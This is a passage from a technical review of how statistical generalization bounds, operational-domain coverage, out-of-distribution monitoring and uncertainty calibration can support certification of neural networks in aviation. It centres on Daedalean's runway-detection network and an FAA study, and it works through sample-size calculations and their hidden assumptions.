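There is also some doubt about what the tighter complexity bounds measure. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, examined some of the tightest compression bounds and found that most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of training data. Such bounds may show how well the compression worked but explain little about why the original network generalizes.

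Surrogates may be more useful to aviation for checking a converted network. Bazinet and colleagues compared each of two language models with a version whose weights they had rounded to four bits, and bounded the difference in error rate at about 2 percentage points. The comparison needs no labels, so engineers could use it on a large supply of flight images to check what quantization has changed. A 2-point difference would still be large for a landing system.

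### Bounds from held-out images

A statistical guarantee based on held-out data does not depend on the network's complexity. Engineers fix the network before drawing the test images, so it cannot have been fitted to them. Each image adds one observation to an average, as in an opinion poll.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. Suppose each error lies between 0 and 1, and the true average is μ. For any positive number s, the expected value of exp(s × (error − μ)) is at most exp(s²/8). If the images are independent, the expected values for n images multiply, which gives at most exp(ns²/8). The chance that the measured average exceeds μ by more than ε is then at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). Choosing s = 4ε makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to averages that are too low, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most

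δ = 2 × exp(−2nε²), and therefore n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses this formula to derive sample sizes for aircraft certification. For a rough check with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 185 images are enough, according to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the number is about 72,500.

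Greater confidence requires relatively few extra images because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from one in a million to one in a billion raises the number of images from 72,500 to about 107,000. Greater precision requires many more because the number grows with 1/ε². With δ at one in a million and ε = 0.001, the test needs 7.25 million images, a hundred times 72,500.

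Measuring the error in metres can require just as many images. Hoeffding's inequality requires the error to have a maximum, and engineers must divide by that maximum to put errors on a scale from 0 to 1. If a sideways error can reach 100 metres and they want the average to within 10 centimetres, ε is 0.001 and they again need 7.25 million images. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided the need for a maximum by assuming that the landing network's errors follow a bell curve, so their bound also depends on that assumption.

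They also estimated that a team of 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label a million images. At that rate, labeling 7.25 million images would take the team most of a year, and recording them at six per second would take over 330 hours of flying. This is expensive but possible for an aircraft manufacturer.

### Failures too rare to see

Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures because it allows for the large fluctuations that occur when a network is wrong about half the time. Even if a network made no errors in testing, the inequality would require about 15 billion images to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 10⁻⁵.

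An exact calculation does much better. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can exclude a failure rate of p at 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%. For p = 10⁻⁵,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000.

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, provided none of them fails. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials. Bazinet and colleagues use the general version of this calculation, which allows any number of failures, and note that no tighter bound on the error rate exists for such trials.

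A test plan that allows no failures is risky if the network is only somewhat better than required. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one. Its approximate confidence interval implies that showing such a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ takes roughly 770,000 random tests at the usual 95% confidence level, with about four failures expected.

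These numbers are achievable only for the milder failure conditions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists example requirements for functions of an autonomous aircraft, in which failing to detect the runway is a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. About 30,000 approaches without a failure would be enough for that limit. An erroneous latitude is hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷, and would take 30 million. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹, and would take three billion.

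By comparison, flight tests before an airliner is certified might provide only about a thousand flights, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). A thousand flights without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of flights fail. The paper suggests that certification need not initially cover the whole life of an aircraft type. Regulators could first require enough confidence for, say, six months with a small fleet, then use that experience to justify the next six months with a larger one. But this argument also relies on evidence from development that the software may contain no faults. A network with a known error rate on test images cannot provide that evidence, so the rest of the system has to catch its errors.

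### The recommended combination

Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using held-out data for the guarantee and complexity bounds as a check. A large test set gives a fairly tight limit on the error with few assumptions about the model, but it doesn't explain why the network generalizes. Complexity bounds are looser, but they may reveal that a network is larger than its task requires or has overfitted its training data. Balduzzi and colleagues compare the two methods to verifying ordinary software by running it and by analysing it without running it. The FAA study used only the held-out data method, for lack of time.

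Basing the guarantee on held-out data was the right choice, and the CIFAR-10 results of 2026 support it. The case for the additional check is weaker. Kaindl and Kramer thought that complexity bounds could help developers choose between networks, because a compression bound could rank networks in roughly the right order even when its values were far too high. They also cite a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which the best measures tested how well a network withstands changes to its weights. Many measures based on the size of the weights failed to predict which networks would generalize, and Bazinet and colleagues note that some even gave better scores to networks that generalized worse. A developer who wants to detect overfitting can learn more from the difference between training error and validation error, which every project measures anyway.

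### Independence, a fixed distribution and a single test

All the sample sizes above assume independent images. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to write the expected value of a product as the product of the expected values. Consecutive images from one approach show almost the same scene, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that the landing network's errors remained correlated for about three seconds. If each three seconds of video counts as one independent observation, 72,500 observations take about 60 hours of flying. If every image were independent, recording that many at six images a second would take less than three and a half hours.

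Images of the same runway also share its markings, surroundings and slope, even when taken far apart in time. If a network fails at one runway in twenty, a team that records a million images at twenty randomly chosen runways has a 36% chance of including no runway where it fails. For a claim about runways in general, the million images count as only twenty observations. If the network fails at none of the twenty runways, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails at fewer than about 14% of all runways.

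The bounds also assume that test images and operational images come from the same probability distribution. If a network misreads 1% of clear images and 9% of hazy ones, its error rate is 5% on a test set that is half hazy. The rate falls to 1.8% where one image in ten is hazy, and rises to 7.4% at an airport where eight in ten are. A tiny δ does not protect against this difference, because δ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample from the right distribution.

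If engineers know the operational proportions, they can correct for the difference. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes sorting the test cases into classes and weighting each class by its probability in operation. This works only for conditions that someone has thought of and tested, because weighting cannot compensate for a class with no images.

Even a careful imitation of an existing dataset can have a different distribution. Göring and colleagues repeated their ImageNet calculation on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs for the same categories. They measured an error of 37.5%, far above the 23.1% they had guaranteed for the original collection, although having fewer images for comparison probably also increased the error. They had to calculate a new guarantee from the new images, which was 43.0%.

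Developers can also change the distribution themselves. Kaindl and Kramer propose that a team whose bound is too weak collect more training data, especially unusual and difficult cases, and try again. This probably makes the network safer, but the training images no longer occur in their natural proportions, which Kaindl and Kramer warn may invalidate the assumption behind the bound.

Hoeffding's inequality as used above applies to one network that the developers fixed before the test. If they test k networks on the same images and want the guarantee to hold for all of them, they must divide δ by k. For twenty networks, this raises the number of images needed only from 72,500 to about 87,500. Developers can also reuse the images when they modify a network after each test, provided they learn only whether it passed. Over ten tests, the possible sequences of passes and failures can lead to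 at most 1,023 different networks, and about 107,000 images are enough to cover them all. If the developers look at the misread images, however, nobody can list the networks they might have built in response, so they need a new test set.

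## How the operating conditions were defined and covered with data

A generalization bound holds only for one distribution of inputs, so engineers must specify which images it covers before they can guarantee anything about them. A component's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it must work, such as weather, light, distance and angle.

Even a very precise test result can be misleading if the argument that the domain covers real operating conditions is weak. Suppose a team measures an error rate of 2% on 7.25 million independent images, enough to place the true rate within the domain no more than 0.1 percentage points away with near certainty. If 1% of the images in service come from outside the domain, the network may misread all of them, raising its overall error rate to almost 3.1%. These unforeseen images add about ten times as much error as the statistical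 tolerance, and testing more images from inside the domain would not reduce it.

### The stated limits

The landing system's domain covers daytime approaches to hard-surfaced runways by small aircraft flown by sight. Balduzzi and colleagues restrict it to distances between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles (about 0.6 to 3.7 kilometres), so the guidance ends well before touchdown. The traffic system has to work for most of a flight. Its domain includes airspace classes D to G, where air traffic control does not separate aircraft flying by sight from other traffic.

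| Condition | Landing system | Traffic system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light and weather | Daytime visual conditions, sun more than 5° above the horizon, visibility at least 4 km | Daytime visual conditions, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset |
| Place | Active, marked runways in the database | Airspace classes D to G |
| Height | 100 to 2,300 feet above the ground | From 300 feet above the ground to at least 15,000 feet above the ground and 25,000 feet above sea level |
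| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway | At least 10 metres from the other aircraft |
| Direction | Glide slope angle 2.5° to 8°, lateral deviation up to 5°, camera within 30° of the runway's direction | Field of view 66° high and 220° wide |
| Pitch and roll | Up to 20° and 30° | Up to 30° and 60° |

The glide slope angle is the angle at which the aircraft would have to descend to reach the start of the runway. Lateral deviation is an angle that shows how far the aircraft is to one side of the centreline.

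The visibility limit is only slightly greater than the maximum distance to the runway, so a runway two miles away may be barely visible on a day that meets all the conditions. The limits for traffic detection mostly concern the aircraft carrying the camera. They do not restrict the colour of the other aircraft or the background behind it, although a black helicopter is much harder to see against dark ground than against a bright sky.

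### From limits to requirements on the data

Balduzzi and colleagues translate the landing limits into about sixteen parameters. Six give the aircraft's position and orientation. The others include the sun's height and direction, the weather, the season, the size and type of the runway, and the surrounding terrain. Each parameter sets a requirement for the data. For example, if the network must find runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, the training, validation and test images have to cover that range.

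Some requirements apply to the image itself. In the FAA study's examples, the network must work on images with brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5. Software can calculate these values for every image without weather data. It can also brighten a dark image to meet the limits, but Cima and colleagues warn that the result may contain less information than an image that was originally bright. A brightened image could meet the requirement and still differ from everything in the training set.

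A list of parameters covers only what someone thought to include. Cima and colleagues consider an incomplete description of the domain one of the most common pitfalls in applied machine learning. They retell what they call a folklore story about a network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell the time of day. Its developers could have found the fault by counting the photographs with and without tanks at each time of day, but only if they had suspected that the time mattered. Cima and colleagues also suggest that a network might recognise helicopters by a brand logo, which no list of angles and weather conditions would include.

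### Describing the domain from unlabelled images

The proposed remedy is to have an algorithm derive a description of the domain from a large collection of images. The images need no labels, which saves a lot of work, since a trained person takes about 20 seconds to mark the runway in one image, or over 1,100 hours for 200,000 images.

Comparing two collections of raw images is difficult because each image contains so many numbers, 786,432 for a colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels. The algorithm therefore compresses each image first. In an autoencoder, for example, one network reduces the image to a short list of numbers and a second network rebuilds the image from the list. Training makes the rebuilt image as similar to the original as possible, so the list has to preserve the main features. Engineers can then compare the lists from their datasets with the lists from images taken in flight.

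Such a comparison can reveal a difference between two collections but cannot prove that they match. For example, if the algorithm reduced every image to its average brightness and the flight images were much brighter than the training images, the training images could not be a fair sample of them. But equal brightness would prove little, because one collection might show snow and the other pale sand. Longer lists of numbers make such confusion less likely, and engineers can estimate how much the lists leave out by measuring how badly the second network rebuilds the images.

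The numbers in the list usually have no obvious meaning, so a regulator would struggle to compare them with a requirement about weather or distance. Cima and colleagues illustrate the method with handwritten digits rather than aerial images, and the coverage analysis in the FAA study uses only named parameters. Cima and colleagues also describe an automated taxiing system that used an autoencoder to spot unfamiliar images, but its developers did not trust the autoencoder enough to let it enforce safety.

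### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it covers the whole domain, and representative if the conditions in it also occur in the same proportions as in operation. In one chapter, however, Balduzzi and colleagues make the right proportions part of completeness, while in another they treat representativeness as a separate and stronger requirement.

A representative dataset can be incomplete. If one approach image in 100,000 shows a desert runway in low sun, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none. A dataset with equal numbers of images from every condition is complete but not representative, so engineers must weight its results before they can estimate the error in service.

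For the landing system, Daedalean labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Most show the aircraft near the centreline on a descent of 3.5° to 4.5°. Balduzzi and colleagues regard this as a good sign because most approaches in service will be similar. They did not estimate how often each condition occurs in operation. They say a production-level analysis should make that estimate and then check the data against it.

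The runways were probably not representative. Daedalean collected about 20,000 of the images on some 40 approaches in Florida, 25 of them to the same runway, because it planned to fly its demonstration there. EASA studied data quality again in a later research project, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) describe in *MLEAP Final Report*.

### How much of the landing domain contained data

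To measure completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divide the range of each parameter into equal intervals. This cuts the domain into cells, and the coverage ratio is the share of cells that contain at least one image. If m continuous parameters have n intervals each, and other parameters have k₁, k₂ and so on possible values, then

number of cells = nᵐ × k₁ × k₂ × …

They calculated the ratio for three position parameters, each divided into ten intervals, which gives 10³ = 1,000 cells. About 700 of these cells contained training or validation images, a coverage of 70%.

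The coverage ratio depends heavily on the size of the cells. With one interval per parameter, a single image gives 100% coverage. With ten intervals each for distance, glide slope angle and lateral deviation, each cell is about 315 metres long, 0.55° high and 1° wide, and a single photograph taken on a clear morning is enough to cover it.

Most of the empty cells were in places where it is dangerous to fly. The dataset had few steep approaches far to one side of the runway, and few images taken close to the runway with the aircraft pointing well away from it. It had no images of desert surroundings or runways wider than 50 metres, and it needed more images in bad weather. It also had few images with the sun more than 70° above the horizon, but Balduzzi and colleagues were not very concerned because a higher sun affects the camera in practically the same way. They concluded that the data were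 "not complete enough", as they had expected from a collection of moderate size.

The cells were empty because flying there was dangerous, but they still matter because a pilot who has strayed into a steep approach far off the centreline may need reliable guidance more than one on a normal approach. If Daedalean cannot collect images there, it can narrow the stated limits and have the system withhold guidance in those positions.

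Some combinations of parameter values need no data because they lie outside the domain, even though each value is within its own limits. For example, at 0.3 nautical miles on a 2.5° slope, an aircraft over level ground would be only about 86 feet up, below the 100-foot limit.

The FAA study lists about sixteen parameters, many more than these three. The next table adds some of the others, with each continuous parameter divided into ten intervals. The last column shows the best possible coverage from 200,000 images, with no two in the same cell. The number of weather types is an assumption.

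| Parameters | Cells | Best possible coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three for position | 1,000 | 100% |
| Also the camera's direction, pitch and roll | 1 million | 20% |
| Also the sun's height and direction | 100 million | 0.2% |
| Also four seasons, four types of weather, and runway lights on or off | 3.2 billion | 0.006% |

Actual coverage would be far lower, because consecutive images from one approach often fall into the same cell. No company could fill billions of cells by flying, so a company that claims its data are complete has to justify leaving most combinations out.

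### Reducing the number of combinations

In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it does not specify a procedure for showing this. This is an example of the missing guidance on methods that Werner describes. In 2023, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace suggested that developers divide the ODD into parts and check that each contains enough examples. But they demonstrated the check on only two parameters and judged the result by eye, according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

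*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* proposes a fuller procedure. Engineers first merge related parameters where they can, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the parameters depend on one another and remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. They divide what remains into cells, list the empty ones and create new test scenarios for them, repeating the check until every cell contains at least one scenario.

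Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing its five input variables into the chosen intervals gives 55.3 million cells. The team reduced this to 192,000 by considering only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the system's previous advice.

The team then used the laws of motion to exclude encounters that could not become dangerous in time. It counted aircraft as in conflict if they were within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest point, and assumed a maximum climb or descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute. With t seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the present height difference is at most

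100 + 3,200 × t/60 feet.

At ten seconds, this is about 633 feet, so the engineers could omit larger differences. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells (2.62%) contained data. The database had 1.97 million entries, but they came from earlier simulations not designed for coverage.

The limit based on climb rate is a sound reason for leaving cells out, but excluding aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful. An aircraft climbing away from traffic below it is safe only if the system does not advise the pilot to descend. A faulty network might give that advice, and tests that omit these encounters would not find the fault. Ignoring the previous advice carries a similar risk, because a cell then counts as covered even if the tests included only one of the nine possible values.

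The procedure would be harder to apply to the landing system because it needs parameters with a natural order, such as height or brightness, and types of terrain have none. The landing system also takes in camera images, which contain many features that no parameter describes, while VerticalCAS receives a few numbers. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, since one scenario in a cell shows that the system was tested there but not that it gave the right answer.

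### Synthetic images as a filler

Computer-generated images can fill cells that are too dangerous or expensive to reach by aircraft. Daedalean's program, Imaginator, builds three-dimensional scenes from flight surveys or from aerial photographs combined with terrain heights. Engineers choose the weather and the positions of the camera and the sun, and the program renders the picture with exact labels. It can then add the colour fringes, dark corners and noise of a real camera. Daedalean made 30,000 such images for the landing system.

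The company also altered existing images during training by cropping, rotating, mirroring or recolouring them. Because a runway is nearly flat, simple geometry can also show how it would look from a slightly different position. These changes produced about 100 million samples, or roughly 500 for each original training image.

Altered and rendered images may fall outside the domain. For example, mirroring an image of a runway reverses its painted numbers, which no camera will record in service. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore did not alter any validation images, and they kept rendered images in a separate validation set. They also excluded altered and rendered images from the 70% coverage figure.

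This separation matters because synthetic images are more useful for training than for proof. If all the steep, off-centre approaches in a test come from Imaginator, a low error there shows that the network is accurate on Imaginator's images. Engineers still need real images to find out whether that accuracy carries over to flight. Rendered scenes may also lack features that nobody thought to list, although scenes built from real photographs will contain some by accident.

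### Detecting images from outside the domain

Balduzzi and colleagues describe three checks for the landing system's out-of-distribution monitor. The first compares a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors with the stated limits. The second checks brightness, contrast and similar measures. The third uses the network's own uncertainty and is the only one for which the FAA study reports test results.

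The runway extractor consists of four networks with the same design, which Daedalean trained from different random starting weights. Each network estimates the six numbers that describe the runway, together with the uncertainty of its estimates. On a familiar image, the four should roughly agree. On an unfamiliar one, they may give quite different answers. For each of the six numbers, the system calculates

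total variance = average of the four networks' own variances + variance of their four estimates.

Suppose the networks estimate an angle in an image as 8°, 10°, 10° and 12°. The variance of these estimates is 2, and if the networks' own variances average 1, the total is 3. If the average total on the training images was 1.5, this image has a score of 3/1.5 = 2 for the angle. The real calculation combines all six numbers, including how their errors vary together, into a single score. The system rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

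Daedalean expressed the threshold as a multiple of the score that 99% of the training images fall below. It compared several values and chose 0.66, which gave the highest product of precision and recall.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| 0.66 | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 |

In the FAA study, the positives must be the valid runway images that the system accepts, because recall rises with the threshold and a higher threshold rejects fewer images. The study's explanation instead treats rejected images as the positives. At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 96.4% of the valid images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted contained a runway. The valid images it rejected showed runways that were very near, very far away or hard to see.

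The precision alone does not show what share of the unsuitable images the system caught, because it also depends on how many of them the test contained. Out of 1,000 valid images, the system would accept 964, and a precision of 0.986 means that it would also accept about 14 unsuitable ones. Those 14 would be about 1.4% of the unsuitable images if the test contained 1,000 of them, or 14% if it contained 100.

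All the unsuitable images in the test were crops in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway during flights. Balduzzi and colleagues also list approaches outside the stated conditions and images with optical faults as suitable test cases, but report no results for them. The test therefore does not show whether the score would rise for a snow-covered runway or a dirty lens. Four networks trained on the same images may also agree on a wrong answer, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to study how the networks' failures differ.

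Checking images one at a time also cannot show whether the proportions of clear and hazy images have changed. Cima and colleagues suggest using standard statistical tests to compare the distributions of parameters such as altitude and time of day with the expected ones. The uncertainty check was unfinished when Daedalean demonstrated the landing system in Florida, so the company flew with the check switched off.

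## What the landing network's errors on recorded images showed

Daedalean measured the errors of the runway extractor, the network that describes the runway's geometry, on about 12,000 images held out of training. The errors were small on runways that appeared in the training data and much larger on other runways. Balduzzi and colleagues then used errors of this kind to work out a statistical guarantee, which has a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong and mostly concerns the runways in the training data.

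### How the network estimates its own uncertainty

Two of the extractor's six outputs give the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet if they continued into the distance. Three are angles, and the last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold, the near end of the runway. The extractor outputs these rather than the runway's four corners because trees can hide a corner, and a small error in one corner can change the calculated altitude a lot.

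Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image, such as when a distant runway covers so few pixels that even a trained person cannot mark it exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network, and should be larger where it had few training examples. In the extractor's total variance, the average of the four networks' own variances represents the aleatoric part, and the variance of their estimates represents the epistemic part.

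Nobody can label an image with the correct uncertainty, so the networks have to learn it from their own errors. For a single output, training minimises

ln σ + e²/(2σ²),

where e is the error and σ is the standard deviation, or typical size of error, that the network predicts. If the error is 2°, a σ of 1° gives a value of 2.0, a σ of 2° gives 1.19, and a σ of 4° gives 1.51. The value is lowest when σ matches the actual error, so over many images the network learns to predict how wrong it usually is in similar cases. The full version treats all six outputs together and also estimates how their errors vary with one another. Each network therefore produces 27 numbers per image, six estimates and 21 that describe their uncertainty.

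### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

Daedalean used six validation sets of about 2,000 images each. One was a random selection of real images, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Another contained rendered images. Three consisted of whole approaches to runways at Buochs, Brno and Valkaria in Florida, and the training data included other approaches to these runways. The last contained approaches to runways that were absent from the training data.

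The table gives the errors for two of the six outputs, the left-right angle and the distance to the threshold. These errors come from an example partway through training, so the finished network may have done somewhat better. "Within σ" is the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network predicted.

| Validation set | Angle: median | Angle: 95% below | Angle: within σ | Distance: median | Distance: 95% below | Distance: within σ |
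| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random real images | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% | 1.6 px | 18.3 px | 76% |
| Rendered images | 0.1° | 1.0° | 87% | 0.8 px | 7.1 px | 87% |
| Buochs | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% | 1.1 px | 31.9 px | 80% |
| Valkaria | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% | 1.8 px | 12.9 px | 63% |
| Brno | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% | 5.8 px | 51.6 px | 28% |
| Unfamiliar runways | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% | 17.3 px | 312.5 px | 27% |

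If the errors follow a normal distribution and the network predicts their standard deviation, σ, correctly, about 68% of them should be within σ. On unfamiliar runways, only 22% of the angle errors were. If those errors were centred on zero, their true standard deviation was about 3.6 times the predicted one. The errors became much larger, but the predicted uncertainty did not increase enough to match. The results at Brno were also poor, even though the network had trained on other approaches there.

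If the predicted uncertainties are too small, a Kalman filter can give unreliable camera measurements too much weight, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out.

On unfamiliar runways, the errors also had a systematic offset, or bias. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways in its training data. They suggest collecting data from more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more heavily. They attribute a slight bias on the random real images to the training process, which rotated images at random even though pilots usually approached with the wings level.

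Balduzzi and colleagues also examined the images with the largest errors, which fell into three groups. In some, the runway was so far away that it was small and blurred, and its sidelines looked almost parallel. A tiny error in the angle between nearly parallel lines moves the vanishing point a long way. Others showed the last second before the threshold, which is outside the stated operating limits. In the third group, the human label was wrong and the network was right. They concluded that they understood the worst errors and saw no unexpected bias. That is reasonable for the individual images, but the offset on unfamiliar runways still needed correcting.

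The blurring experiments at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria were more encouraging, because blurring the runway almost always increased the error much more than blurring the background. The network was most sensitive to the runway's lines and corners, and to the horizon. At Buochs, the surroundings became more important as the aircraft came closer, and on all three approaches there were periods that Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to examine further. But the network had been trained on all three runways, so the experiments do not show which features it relies on at an unfamiliar runway, where its errors were largest.

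### Comparing the errors with a bell curve

An error of 2° is unremarkable if the network predicted a standard deviation of 3°, but alarming if it predicted 0.2°. To compare errors across images, Balduzzi and colleagues divide each one by its predicted standard deviation:

normalized error = (estimate − true value) / predicted standard deviation.

Suppose the four networks' combined estimate of an angle is 10°, with a predicted variance of 3, and the true angle is 12°. The standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73°, so the normalized error is (10 − 12)/√3 ≈ −1.15. If the predictions are right and the errors are normal, normalized errors from all images should follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mean other than 0 indicates a bias. A standard deviation below 1 means the predicted variances are too large.

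Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the normalized errors against this curve and found a roughly normal shape on both training and validation images. The validation errors fitted slightly less well, mostly because of the unfamiliar runways. The combined estimate of the four networks was too cautious on average, because the networks disagreed more than their errors justified. This was surprising because networks with the same design and training data would normally be expected to agree too much. Balduzzi and colleagues thought it might be a sign of instability in the networks.

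They also made a quantile plot, sorting the errors by size and comparing each with the value a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Most points lay close to the expected line, but those for the largest errors, in both directions, did not.

The largest errors matter most for safety but barely affect the overall shape of the curve. Suppose 99.9% of normalized errors follow the standard bell curve, and the other 0.1% follow one that is five times as wide. The overall standard deviation is then 1.01 instead of 1, and the histogram looks practically the same. But errors larger than 5 occur about once in 3,150 images instead of once in 1.7 million. A set of 12,000 images would contain about four of them, which would appear as a few stray points at the ends of the quantile plot.

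Balduzzi and colleagues nevertheless describe their plots and the design of the system as strong evidence of normality. The plots support normality for typical errors, but the assumption is unproven at best for rare ones. Balduzzi and colleagues also say that a full assessment should add quantitative methods.

Conformal prediction is one method that does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to the boxes that networks draw around runways. Engineers measure the errors on a separate set of images, find the margin that would have covered, say, 95% of them, and add it to each new box. The new images must still resemble those used to set the margin, and establishing a margin that fails only once in a million images would take about a million images.

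To correct the excessive caution, Balduzzi and colleagues suggest adding more networks to the group, investigating why the networks disagree, or rescaling the predicted uncertainties afterwards. Rescaling could be dangerous on unfamiliar runways, where the predicted uncertainties were already too small. The normalized errors for the left-right angle had a standard deviation of about 0.65, so the obvious correction is to multiply all the predicted standard deviations for that angle by 0.65. If the errors on unfamiliar runways are normal and centred on zero, this would reduce the share within one predicted standard deviation from 22% to about 14%.

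A later network needed the opposite correction. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find the corners of a runway and predict their own uncertainty. The uncertainty predicted by the network they examined matched its errors well but was slightly too low, and they suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, which a correction based on familiar images does not fix.

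### A guarantee for a million images

If the normalized errors are normal and independent, the average of n of them is also normal, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. Here σ is the standard deviation of the normalized errors themselves. With probability 1 − δ, the measured average is then within

√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

of the true average. The function erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities under a bell curve. For δ = 0.05, √2 × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is 1.96, the familiar multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

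Balduzzi and colleagues wanted limits on both the mean and the spread of all six outputs, with a total chance of failure of one in ten million. They divided this chance by twelve, so δ is 10⁻⁷/12, and the multiplier is about 5.76. They took σ to be at most 5, a cautious choice given that the measured values were all below 0.75. For a million images,

5.76 × 5 / √1,000,000 ≈ 0.029.

The true average should therefore be within 0.029 predicted standard deviations of the measured one. A similar but longer calculation gives the limits for the spread. The table shows the results for two of the outputs.

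| Normalized error | Vanishing point, horizontal | Left-right angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured mean | 0.2843 | 0.0242 |
| Measured standard deviation | 0.5696 | 0.6455 |
| Guaranteed range of the true mean | 0.255 to 0.313 | −0.005 to 0.053 |
| Guaranteed range of the true standard deviation | 0.37 to 0.739 | 0.464 to 0.789 |

The mean can be close to zero even when the errors are large, because errors to the left cancel errors to the right. A small standard deviation of the normalized errors only shows that the errors are small compared with the standard deviations the network predicts. If the network is wrong by 3° and predicted a standard deviation of 5°, the normalized error is only 0.6. Valentin and colleagues therefore also report the predicted standard deviations, which are typically about one pixel for their network.

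The ranges for four of the six outputs, including the vanishing point's horizontal position, do not include zero, so on these figures the network has a small but consistent bias in those four. Yet Balduzzi and colleagues treat a mean error of zero as established when they analyse the filter that smooths the position estimates. Cima and colleagues call the assumption of a zero mean error crucial for most filters, since averaging over time cannot remove an error that always has the same sign.

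### What the guarantee assumes

Daedalean had no labelled test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. Balduzzi and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation from the validation images and assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that a hypothetical test set of a million images would give the same values. With 12,000 independent images, the same formula would put the true mean only within about 0.26 of the measured one, a range nine times as wide as with a million. Developers had also used the validation images to choose between networks, so the measured errors may be too low.

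A real test set of that size would take about 46 hours of flying and six weeks of labelling by 20 people, which seems reasonable for a product meant for certification.

The calculation also left out one runway. The network's errors on that runway had a substantial bias, probably because of a lack of training data, and would have shifted the calculated glide slope up or down. Balduzzi and colleagues disclose the omission and explain that including the runway would have skewed their later analysis of the filter. But they also present the validation data as a measure of how well the network generalizes to arbitrary runways, and the omitted runway is some of the most useful evidence for that. For example, if it had supplied a sixth of the images, with a mean normalized error of 2, and the other images had a mean of zero, the overall mean would have been 0.33, more than ten times the guaranteed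 margin of 0.029.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The formula also requires independent errors. Cima and colleagues describe two ways a network can fail on consecutive images. It may have an isolated fault that changing a single pixel would remove, so the next image is no more likely than any other to cause a large error. Or the aircraft may be in conditions that are difficult or poorly covered by the training data, and the errors continue as long as those conditions last. They recommend measuring average errors separately for different parts of the operating domain, so that good results in one part cannot hide bad ones in another.

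To find out how long the landing network's errors persisted, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the correlation ρₜ between errors t frames apart and added up the values:

τ = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …).

Correlation between errors multiplies the variance of their average by τ, so n correlated images estimate the average error only as precisely as n/τ independent ones. If errors on consecutive images have a correlation of 0.5 and all other pairs are uncorrelated, τ is 2, and 1,000 images give the same precision as 500 independent ones.

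Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, τ was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five outputs that Balduzzi and colleagues list. For the left-right angle it was 3.0 seconds, or 18 frames at six frames a second. They call the correlation significant but do not include it in their guarantee. The correction is simple to make from their figures. A million frames are worth about 1,000,000/18, or 55,600, independent ones, and the margin becomes

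5.76 × 5 / √55,600 ≈ 0.12,

about four times the published value. Restoring the margin of 0.029 would take 18 million frames, or over 830 hours of flying.

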